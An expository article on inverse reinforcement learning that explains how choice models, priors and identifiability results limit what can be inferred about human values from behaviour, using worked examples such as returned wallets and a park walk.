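# Inverse reinforcement learning and normative priors: what can be inferred about human values from behaviour

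## The problem of inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring what an agent values from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a taxi driver, a pilot, a foraging animal or another program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a goal as a numerical score, called the reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that IRL is related to the study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology, which also tries to infer what people want from their choices.

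AI safety researchers became interested in IRL because nobody knows how to specify human values by hand as a reward function, and a machine that could infer them from behaviour would make this unnecessary. But the same behaviour is consistent with many different values. A woman who walks to work may enjoy walking, or she may have misread the bus timetable. To choose between such explanations, an observer has to make assumptions about what people care about and how well they pursue it. These assumptions are normative priors, and they cannot be derived from the behaviour itself.

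### Decision problems, policies and rewards

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions made step by step. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car on a congested freeway while a second car tries to merge from the ramp. A state s is a snapshot of the situation, such as the positions and speeds of both cars. An action a is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth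 8.1 now.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it:

V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q.

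Writing a reward function by hand is harder than it looks. For the merge, Arora and Doshi try +1 for an action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the junction and −1 for an action that increases it. This rewards matching the traffic's speed but not keeping a safe distance, so the designer has to add a term for distance and balance the two terms by trial and error.

Many methods simplify the task by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures something like speed or distance and each weight w represents how much the agent cares about it. The learner then only has to find the weights. But the researcher chooses the features, so if a driver cares about something that no feature measures, the learned reward will omit it, however much data the learner has.

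### Turning the problem around

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. This formulation assumes that the agent is optimizing a reward function.

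Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms for MDPs and described the central difficulty, which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. They chose among these reward functions by looking for the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They offered this as a natural heuristic, and the behaviour itself provides no evidence for it.

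Less degenerate cases are easy to find. Ramachandran and Amir describe a world of four states in which the agent keeps returning to one state, s₁. Its preferred action there leads by chance back to s₁ or on to s₂ or s₃. The agent may like being in s₁, or it may go there only to reach s₂ or s₃.

The usual reason for inferring a reward function, despite the difficulty, instead of just copying actions is that a copied policy breaks when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, observe that even a slight change, such as in how reliably actions have their usual effect, can make a learned policy useless. The reward function still applies after such a change, and the agent can use it to plan again. For example, a driver used to dry roads has to drive differently on a wet one but still wants to arrive without a collision.

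Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a machine may have to outperform the person it learns from, and that people may want to inspect what it has learned. A system that knows what the demonstrator wanted can avoid the mistakes a copy would repeat, provided it can tell which acts were mistakes. Arora and Doshi describe the best-known early success, in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

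Success of this kind is weaker evidence about values than it seems. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Because the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of features, a learner that encounters every feature as often as the expert does earns the same total reward whatever the weights are, so it never needs to know them. Skalse and Abate conclude that whether the inferred preferences are the true ones is unimportant to someone who wants a good imitation, but is all that matters to someone who wants to understand the demonstrator. Anyone who asks about human values has the second aim, and a policy that flies a helicopter well does not show that the inferred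 preferences are the true ones.

### Three models of how people choose

To infer an agent's rewards from its actions, an observer needs a rule that links them. Ng and Russell used the simplest rule, which is that the agent is optimal and always takes an action with the highest Q-value. This makes the mathematics easier, but a single mistake by the agent rules out its true reward function.

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips. Better actions are more likely, in the following proportion:

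P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the agent's choices follow the values of the actions. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. If two actions differ in value by 1, the agent chooses the better one about 73 per cent of the time with β = 1 and about 95 per cent with β = 3. Errors that lose more value are rarer, which is a reasonable assumption about people in many settings.

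Two papers describe β as something the observer supplies. Ramachandran and Amir call it the degree of confidence "we have" in the agent's ability to choose well, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise ties it to our judgement of the expert's optimality.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies a similar formula to whole courses of action. The probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the feature totals in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula by choosing the one that adds no further preference among paths.

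One of their examples shows how the maximum entropy model differs from the Boltzmann model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. The road divides in two at A; one branch runs straight to B and the other divides again. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model assigns probabilities at each junction separately, so it gives the direct route one half and the other two a quarter each.

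The example can be run in reverse, to infer what drivers want from the routes they take. If a third of all drivers take each route, then under maximum entropy they are indifferent between the routes. Under the Boltzmann model, two thirds of them chose the branch that divides again, so that branch must be worth more to them than the other, by ln 2 divided by β. Whether we infer a preference from the same records therefore depends on which model we choose.

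Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. The model's most likely route shared 78.79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. A Boltzmann-type model reached 77.30 per cent, and a model that fitted no preferences and assumed drivers take the fastest road reached 72.38 per cent.

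The improvement was statistically significant and useful for route prediction, but it is weak evidence of what the drivers valued. Three quite different accounts of their preferences scored within seven points of one another, and the researchers had no independent record of the drivers' aims to check the weights against.

Skalse and Abate treat these as the standard models of the field, with a later variant, maximum causal entropy, in place of the original. They also hold that all of them are misspecified for human beings, meaning that people do not choose as the models assume. They write that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

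### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir proposed to give up the search for a single one and to compute a probability for each. Write D for the observed behaviour, a list of states and the actions that the agent took in them. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The term on the left is the posterior, the probability of a reward function R after seeing the behaviour D. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the behaviour if R were the agent's reward function. The choice model determines the likelihood, which under Boltzmann rationality is the product of the choice probabilities of the observed actions. P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before seeing any behaviour.

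Both terms on the right, the likelihood and the prior, depend on assumptions. The framework does not require a particular choice model; as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each model results in a different likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. An observer with no opinion can spread probability evenly over all rewards within some range. One who thinks most states hardly matter to the agent can use a Gaussian or Laplacian distribution, which concentrates probability near zero. For an agent with a definite goal, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. For a dungeon game, they built a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked no longer matters to a player who already has the treasure.

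These choices of prior are technical in a dungeon game, but applying a Laplacian prior to a person means assuming that he or she cares about few things. Leaving the prior unstated does not avoid such assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the agent is optimal and its policy fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, even though Ng and Russell had presented their method as a search for the widest margin.

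Computing the full posterior is rarely feasible, so the usual method takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, visiting each in proportion to its probability, and uses the average of those visited as the estimate. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that being able to compare any two reward functions is enough for this walk. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states with two kinds of flawed agent: one that had not finished learning and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Because they had generated the rewards themselves, they could measure the error, and their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

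### A worked example: ten wallets

Imagine a person who finds ten wallets over the years, returns eight and keeps two. There are two actions, and the decision is over in one step, so the Q of each action is just its reward. Let Δ be the reward for returning a wallet minus the reward for keeping it. The Boltzmann formula becomes

P(return) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Divide the probability of returning by the probability of keeping and take the logarithm, and β and Δ appear only as a product:

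βΔ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Every pair of numbers with this product fits the record equally well.

| β | Δ | The person this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | Chooses with great care and slightly prefers to return wallets |
| 1 | 1.39 | Chooses with moderate care and has a moderate preference for returning them |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Cares a great deal about returning wallets and chooses carelessly |
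| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers to keep wallets and tends to do the opposite of what he or she prefers |

Only the convention that β is positive rules out the last row, and observing more wallets does not help to distinguish the others. After ten wallets the estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of about 0.79; after a thousand, with 800 returned, the error falls to 0.08. The product is then known quite precisely, but the rows of the table still fit the data equally well. Because their likelihoods are equal, the evidence leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. An observer who began by thinking the careful, nearly indifferent person three times as probable as the careless, honest one will still think so after a thousand wallets.

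The other choice models give answers that look more definite. An optimal agent with any preference between returning and keeping wallets would have made the same choice all ten times, so if the person is optimal, their mixed record implies that Δ is zero and they do not care either way. The maximum entropy formula has no β and yields Δ = 1.39, but only because its choice of units amounts to setting β to 1.

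The scale matters as soon as anyone compares one choice with another. Suppose that the person who returns eight wallets out of ten also drinks tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two. With a single β for all choices, the inferred preference for returning wallets is exactly as strong as the inferred preference for tea. Most people would reject this, because they would attribute the two kept wallets to weakness or a bad day and the two coffees to a liking for variety. An observer can build that judgement into the model by using a different β for wallets than for hot drinks, but the counts are the same in both cases, so they give no evidence that β should differ.

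Δ also combines every reason the person may have had, from sympathy with the owner to the hope of a finder's fee. Wallets found with nobody watching, or with no address inside, would help separate some of these reasons but would not determine β.

### Two things called a normative prior

The wallet example lacks what Mindermann and Armstrong call "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about a person's reward function or planner that observation cannot supply, but that an observer needs in order to infer a reasonable answer. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases. An example of a normative assumption is "This person usually chooses carefully where money is concerned." The observer reasons from this assumption, so it changes what they conclude about the person.

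In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) use "normative prior" in a different sense, to mean a norm classifier, a language model that labels descriptions of actions as socially acceptable or not. They trained it on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the proper thing, so the text is already labelled. The classifier takes a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" and returns a score for how acceptable the behaviour is. Al Nahian and colleagues use that score as a second signal when they train an agent on a task. In their example, a robot in a post office earns its ordinary reward for stamping forms and nothing for helping a customer, so the classifier's score adds an incentive to help.

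The post-office example involves no inference about what the customer values. The classifier affects what a machine does by applying the standards of the people who supplied the labels, in this case those of a Western society when the strips appeared. It counts as a prior because it is in place before the agent starts its task, though it is itself learned from data. Evidence for one kind of prior therefore does little to support the other. An experiment in which a classifier makes an agent more considerate does not help determine β in the wallet example. Likewise, knowing the correct β for every human being would not settle whose norms a post-office robot should follow.

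### The claim about stability

Both ideas support a broader claim that ethical priors give AI systems a more stable basis for alignment with human values than short-term feedback does. Short-term feedback means ratings or comparisons that people give right after seeing an output, before anyone knows its consequences. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to such comparisons and trains a system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

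Different authors have argued for parts of this claim. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that IRL methods, however powerful they become, cannot infer a reasonable human reward function from behaviour alone, so they need some normative assumption. This supports the need for a prior but leaves open whether any particular prior is stable. Al Nahian and colleagues come closer to arguing for stability. They object that demonstrations are expensive to collect, do not always generalise, and may not convey how important it is to avoid certain acts, whereas a classifier can learn norms once and be used in many tasks. However, they compare their approach with demonstrations and with agents trained on task reward alone, so the further claim about RLHF, that immediate ratings lead a system astray and a prior would do better, needs separate evidence.

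"Stable" is also ambiguous. A classifier trained on old comic strips will produce the same judgments year after year and across tasks. Whether that is good depends on whether the judgments were right to begin with and whether the people it serves still agree with them.

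## What can be recovered when the decision rule is known

In the wallet example, the observer did not know β, so they could not tell a careful person with a slight preference from a careless one with a strong preference. Suppose the observer now knows the rule by which the person turns values into choices, including β, knows how the environment responds to each action, and has watched long enough to know the person's policy exactly. Some ambiguity about the person's values still remains, and mathematicians can say exactly how much.

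The simplest case is Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, which fits anything an optimal person does. Under Boltzmann rationality, a zero reward gives every action the same Q and therefore the same probability, so it fits only a person who picks at random, not someone who returns 800 wallets out of 1,000.

Under the optimality model, a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, because every action ties for best and the model does not specify how an agent chooses among tied actions. Skalse and Abate assume that an optimal agent takes every action that ties for best at least some of the time. A person who never keeps a wallet then cannot have a reward of zero. Skalse and Abate prove that without some such assumption about ties, an optimal agent's behaviour does not determine which policies are optimal for it.

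### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Three ways of altering a reward function account for most of what remains open. The most familiar is scaling:

R′ = cR, where c is a positive number

Scaling the reward by a positive constant c multiplies the value of every policy by c, so the best policy stays the best and an optimal agent behaves as before. Scaling does change how a Boltzmann agent behaves. At β = 1, doubling the difference in value between two actions from 1 to 2 raises the probability that the agent picks the better one from 73 to 88 per cent. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the scale of the reward.

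Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the woman who walks to work has a route that crosses a park, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds 9 to the step that takes her into the park and subtracts 10 from the step that takes her out. If she leaves on the next step, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 at the moment she enters, so it cancels the gain. If she sits down on a bench and never leaves, shaping subtracts 1 at each further step, and the discounted total of these losses is also 9.

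The same thing happens on every path. The added terms form a sum in which each potential appears twice with opposite signs, except the first:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping changes the total reward by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts. It therefore raises or lowers the value of all her options equally, and neither an optimal agent nor a Boltzmann agent changes its behaviour. The original reward may describe a woman who is indifferent to parks, while the shaped one describes a woman who is delighted to arrive in a park, slightly bored once she is there and sorry to leave, but both women take the same walks. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a shorter example of this ambiguity, in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

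The third alteration, next-state redistribution, applies when the reward for an action depends on what the action leads to. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), for every state s and action a, summing over s′

Suppose a lever brings help with probability 0.5. Reward A gives 2 if help comes and 0 otherwise, while reward B gives the reverse. Pulling the lever is worth 1 on average under both. If the only alternative is worth 0.5, an optimal agent pulls the lever under both rewards, and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 pulls it about 62 per cent of the time under both. An agent with reward A wants help and an agent with reward B wants to be left alone, but an observer cannot distinguish them by their choices in this setting, however many choices are observed.

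Redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an outcome that cannot occur, because an outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the average. An observer therefore learns nothing about how much someone would value a thing by watching them in a place where it never happens.

### What each choice model leaves open

For a Boltzmann agent with a known β, Skalse and Abate prove that this list is complete. Two rewards produce the same Boltzmann policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. They prove the same for maximum causal entropy, the model in which an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

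E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions, and α is the weight given to H.

The optimality model leaves far more open. One can choose a new value ψ(s) for every state and then set the rewards however one likes, as long as the best actions in each state reach that value and the others fall short of it:

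Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s), with equality only for actions that were optimal under R

If a person always chooses the option with the highest reward, their choices do not show how far the other options fall short. Suppose a man reads every evening, though he could also visit a friend or watch television. A reward of 3 for reading, 2 for visiting and 0 for television fits his behaviour, but so does 3 for reading, 0 for visiting and 2 for television. If his eyesight fails and he can no longer read, the first reward predicts that he will visit his friend and the second that he will watch television. His past choices give no evidence for one prediction over the other.

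A man who sometimes strays from his best option reveals more about his preferences than one who never does. With β = 1, the first reward predicts that he reads on 70.5 per cent of evenings, visits on 26.0 per cent and watches television on 3.5 per cent, and the second reward swaps the last two figures. His lapses therefore show what he likes second best, provided that they follow the Boltzmann rule. Much of what an observer learns by moving from the optimality model to the Boltzmann model comes from these errors, and it is only as reliable as the assumption about how people err.

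Skalse and Abate judge how much the remaining ambiguity matters by whether two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They prove that this holds exactly when the rewards differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. A Boltzmann or causal entropy policy leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, so every reward that fits it ranks all policies correctly. An optimal policy does not determine the ranking, except in a world with one state and two actions or in a few special cases, such as when a person is indifferent between everything.

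This helps anyone who wants to use the learned reward in the same setting where they learned it. An observer of the lever can choose either A or B and still rank every plan of action correctly.

### Taking the reward somewhere else

Suppose the lever is repaired, so that it brings help with probability 0.9. Pulling it is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under reward A, but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under reward B, which is less than the 0.5 from the alternative. A machine that had inferred B would not pull the lever for a person who wanted help, even though B fit all of that person's earlier behaviour.

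This weakens Russell's argument that a reward function, unlike a copied policy, still applies when the environment changes. The person's actual reward function does still apply, but the inferred one is only one of many that fit their behaviour in the old environment, and these may imply different behaviour in the new one.

However small a change in the environment is, some pair of rewards that agreed before it will disagree afterwards. Suppose the repair raises the probability of help only from 0.5 to 0.51. Rewards A and B now give 1.02 and 0.98, and they still agree. But a reward of 1 + k for help and 1 − k for no help fits the original behaviour just as well, because it averages 1 at the old setting for any k. At the new setting it averages 1 + 0.02k, which is 3 if k is 100 and −1 if k is −100, so those two rewards disagree.

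Skalse and Abate prove this in general, using a measure of distance between rewards called STARC. They remove any difference that comes from shaping or redistribution, rescale both rewards to the same length, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Comparing the raw numbers would mislead, because R and 100R look very different but rank policies alike. Likewise, 0.001R and −0.001R look nearly the same but rank policies in opposite orders. Regret is the value lost by following one policy instead of a better one, measured here as a share of the range between the best policy and the worst. A small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and the converse also holds.

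By this measure, if the dynamics change in even one state, the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as the measure allows. This holds for all three standard choice models and for any other model in which redistribution does not affect behaviour.

A change in the discount rate has the same effect, through potential shaping. In the park example, the bonus of 9 for entering and the penalty of 10 for leaving cancelled because γ was 0.9. If γ falls to 0.5, crossing the park is worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the woman will go out of her way to cross it if she has the shaped reward, but not if she has the original one. The only exceptions are environments where the person's actions don't affect what happens next, so they never have to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

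Shaping remains harmless when the dynamics change, because it cancels on every path, and redistribution remains harmless when the discount rate changes, because it leaves averages unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that changing where the person starts is also harmless. An observer who has watched someone set off from home can therefore apply the learned reward to a day that begins at the office, as long as everything else works as before. But those who study what people value usually want to know what people would want if other things were different, and the guarantees don't extend to those cases.

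### Watching the same person in several environments

If a new environment separates rewards that agreed in the old one, an observer can learn by watching the person in both. Suppose that a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 uses the lever at both settings, and let x be its reward for help and y its reward for no help. If we take the alternative to be worth 0.5, the agent's choices at the first setting show that the lever is worth 1 there, and its choices at the second show that it is worth 1.8:

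0.5x + 0.5y = 1
0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8

The only solution is x = 2 and y = 0, which is reward A. However, choices reveal only differences in value, so the same constant could be added to x, y and the alternative without changing the choices.

If the agent is optimal, the second setting shows only that the agent still pulls the lever. That rules out B but not, for instance, 3 for help and −1 for no help. The settings also have to be far enough apart. With settings of 0.5 and 0.9, the two averages differ by 0.4(x − y), so an error of 0.01 in that difference shifts the estimate of x − y by 0.025. With settings of 0.5 and 0.51, they differ by 0.01(x − y), and the same error shifts the estimate by 1.

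The method extends to larger problems. For a maximum entropy agent with α = 1 and a reward that depends on the state and the action, Shehab and colleagues write out every reward that fits a given policy. If the reward stays the same over time and the horizon has no end, their formula becomes

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Every choice of the function ν gives another reward that fits. A second environment with different dynamics gives a second equation for the same r, with a different policy and a different ν. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state, the values of the two ν functions. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, and if the environments differ enough, r is determined up to a constant added to every reward.

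Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied this case in 2021 and showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for agents that maximise causal entropy. Cao and colleagues also let the reward depend only on the state and the action. Pulling the lever therefore earns the same reward whatever follows, so any value the agent places on help must appear as a reward in the next state. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the outcome as well, and find further ambiguity that does not appear in the simpler form.

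Using extra environments also requires assuming that the person wants the same things in all of them and chooses by the same rule. An experimenter can ensure this with a simulated agent, but it is doubtful with people. Someone who moves to another city or comes into money may begin to want different things, and the observer would mistake the change for information about fixed preferences. An observer of human life also usually cannot set the dynamics, and has to rely on whatever variety circumstances provide.

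### Priors about the form of the reward

The other way to narrow the set of possible rewards is to make an assumption about the reward's form. Shehab and colleagues do this for rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity is greater than usual. In a task with a fixed number of steps, ν can take a different value in every state at every step. A task with 10 states and 20 steps therefore has 200 free values, and any choice of them gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly.

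One possible assumption is that the reward changes as seldom as possible. Finding the solution with the fewest changes is hard in most problems of this type, but here a simple procedure finds it exactly in polynomial time. The procedure starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending the current interval as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour within it. When no constant reward can, it marks a change and starts a new interval. This gives the fewest intervals because each one reaches back as far as possible.

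An observer can partly test this prior, unlike the assumption about β. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a constant reward has to satisfy 800 equations with only 240 unknowns, so most policies fit no constant reward. If a policy does fit one, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the person's preferences to have been changing in just the way that produces the same policy. The observer can't rule this out, because some changing rewards always fit the policy equally well.

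Assuming a constant reward narrows the set of possible rewards so much partly because a deadline works like observing the person in several environments. At the last step, only the immediate reward counts, so the person's choices show how the actions in each state compare. One step earlier, the choices also depend on where each action leads. If the reward has not changed, the observer can subtract the immediate part, already known from the last step, to find how good the next states are.

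The procedure places each change at the earliest step at which it could have occurred, but another solution with equally few changes may place it later. The method's estimate of when a person changed their mind therefore partly reflects a convention of the algorithm.

Shehab and colleagues also consider a prior under which the reward is always a mixture of a few features, while the weights on those features change. Most methods need a researcher to supply the features, but this one looks for them itself. If we write the rewards at successive steps as the columns of a table, the number of features needed is the table's rank, which is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Minimising rank is hard, so they use convex relaxations, which replace the problem with an easier one that has a similar solution. The features found this way are patterns in the numbers,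 and a researcher still has to decide whether a pattern represents, say, safety or speed.

In tests on gridworlds (small artificial mazes made of squares), Shehab and colleagues report rewards that were easier to interpret and transferred better than those from existing methods. Both priors favour simple explanations, and the researchers appeal to Occam's razor for the first. This is often reasonable in engineering, where someone designed the task and probably kept it simple. The theorem is about the algorithm, however, and does not establish whether human preferences are simple in the same sense.

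### When the choice model is slightly wrong

So far the observer has known the true decision rule. In practice, the observer assumes one rule while the person follows another, and picks a reward that would explain the person's behaviour under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate call the assumed rule robust to an error if the observer always infers a reward equivalent to the true one despite that error. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards rank all policies alike, or only that they have the same optimal policies.

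Their condition for robustness is short. An error is harmless if, and only if, the person behaves as the assumed rule predicts for somebody with an equivalent reward. The observer then attributes that equivalent reward to the person, and no harm follows. From this condition they derive which errors each model tolerates:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
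|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None; the ranking is already uncertain without any error | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | A wrong β | Any rule under which the person may take every action but takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α | No simple description |

An observer can tolerate a wrong β because, as with the wallets, only the product of β and the values affects behaviour. Someone with β = 2 and reward R behaves exactly like someone with β = 1 and reward 2R. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 1 for the first person infers 2R, which overstates how strongly that person feels but ranks every policy correctly. The ambiguity between the rows with positive β in the wallet table therefore does not matter for ranking policies.

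This works only if a single β covers all of the person's choices. Suppose the person who returns wallets as often as they drink tea is careless about wallets and careful about drinks. An observer who assumes one β still gets the direction of both preferences right, but misses that the preference for returning wallets is much stronger, and so will misjudge trade-offs between the two. This case falls under the third column of the table, not the second.

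The third column still requires a strong condition, which is that in every situation the action a person takes most often is the best one for them. If someone puts off a medical appointment six times out of ten but would be better off going, the condition fails, and a Boltzmann observer will infer that they prefer to put it off.

Even two standard models can lead to different conclusions about what is best. In the example of three routes from A to B, one branch leads straight to B and the other divides again. If the direct route is better than each of the others by 0.5, a maximum causal entropy agent with α = 1 takes it only 45 per cent of the time, because the other branch gives the agent a second choice to randomise over. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality sees the agent take the other branch more often and wrongly infers that it is better.

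The optimality model tolerates no error in the assumed decision rule, because an optimal policy reveals only which actions are best, and any error changes what we infer about them. A Boltzmann policy also reveals the scale of the reward. Scale does not affect how the reward ranks policies, so an error that affects only the scale is harmless.

#### Errors from limited data

An observer has only finite data, so their estimate of a person's policy is always slightly off. Skalse and Abate prove that no choice model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee that a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. This result covers both the Boltzmann and the causal entropy models.

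Weak preferences are hard to infer. With β = 1, someone who prefers one action by 0.01 takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point takes about 40,000 observations, and until then the observer may well get the preference backwards. Requiring every reward function to have a minimum size does not help, because potential shaping can add the same arbitrarily large term to two reward functions without affecting behaviour. Two large reward functions can therefore be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

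STARC measures regret relative to the full range of what is at stake for the person, and here that range is tiny. A machine that misjudges a preference of 0.01 is therefore completely wrong by this measure, but the error hardly matters to the person.

#### Errors about the discount rate and the dynamics

Mistakes about how the person discounts the future, or about how the environment works, are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that all three standard models need the exact discount rate and the exact dynamics to guarantee the right optimal policies. In 2024 they found that values close to the true ones do not guarantee even roughly correct rewards, contrary to what they had supposed in the earlier paper. However small the error in either quantity, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance holds in every case. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a 60-degree angle between the rescaled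 rewards, where 90 degrees would mean that they had nothing in common.

The park shows how this can happen. Suppose two women discount at 0.89, while the observer assumes 0.9. The women share the same ordinary preferences, but each woman's reward also includes potential shaping at her own discount rate. For the first woman the potential of the park is 1,000, so entering it adds 890 to her reward and leaving it subtracts 1,000. For the second the potential is −1,000, and the signs are reversed. These amounts cancel at 0.89, so the women behave identically and the observer must attribute the same reward to both. But at the observer's rate of 0.9, crossing the park is worth 890 − 900 = −10 to the first woman and +10 to the second, so no single answer can be close to the truth about both. Judging the result at 0.89 does not solve the problem, because the rewards that fit the behaviour under the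 observer's assumption of 0.9 then disagree with one another.

Errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be difficult to establish afterwards which rate an agent used. There may be no correct rate for humans. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which means that value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. All three standard models assume instead that it falls by the same proportion at every step.

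The theorems, however, cover the worst case over all possible rewards, including many that are absurd as descriptions of a person, such as a penalty of 1,000 for leaving a park when the person's other preferences amount to 5 or 10. An observer who excludes such rewards may well get a usable answer from a discount rate that is nearly right. But by construction the absurd rewards fit the behaviour as well as the sensible ones do, so the observer has to exclude them based on existing beliefs about people.

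Skalse and Abate examine what happens when the observer considers only some of the possible rewards. Errors that were harmless before remain harmless, and some harmful ones may become harmless too. Their example is a prior under which the person gets a reward from one particular transition and from nothing else. A wrong discount rate is then harmless, but only because the rate no longer affects which policy is best. The person has a single thing to gain, so they never have to weigh it against anything sooner or later. Someone choosing between an evening with friends now and a qualification in three years does not fit that prior, and the observer needs the discount rate to interpret their choice.

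## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

A man who keeps putting off a medical appointment may not want to go, or he may want to go and keep failing to. An observer who knew how his values produce his choices could often tell which. Nobody knows this for humans, so the observer has to infer it from the same behaviour used to infer the values.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that no observer can do both without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R), in which the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π that the person follows:

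p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the environment and the policy π perfectly, so the problem cannot be due to a shortage of data. The observer can already predict everything the person will do and would learn nothing from watching more, but still cannot tell how to split π into the planner p and the reward function R.

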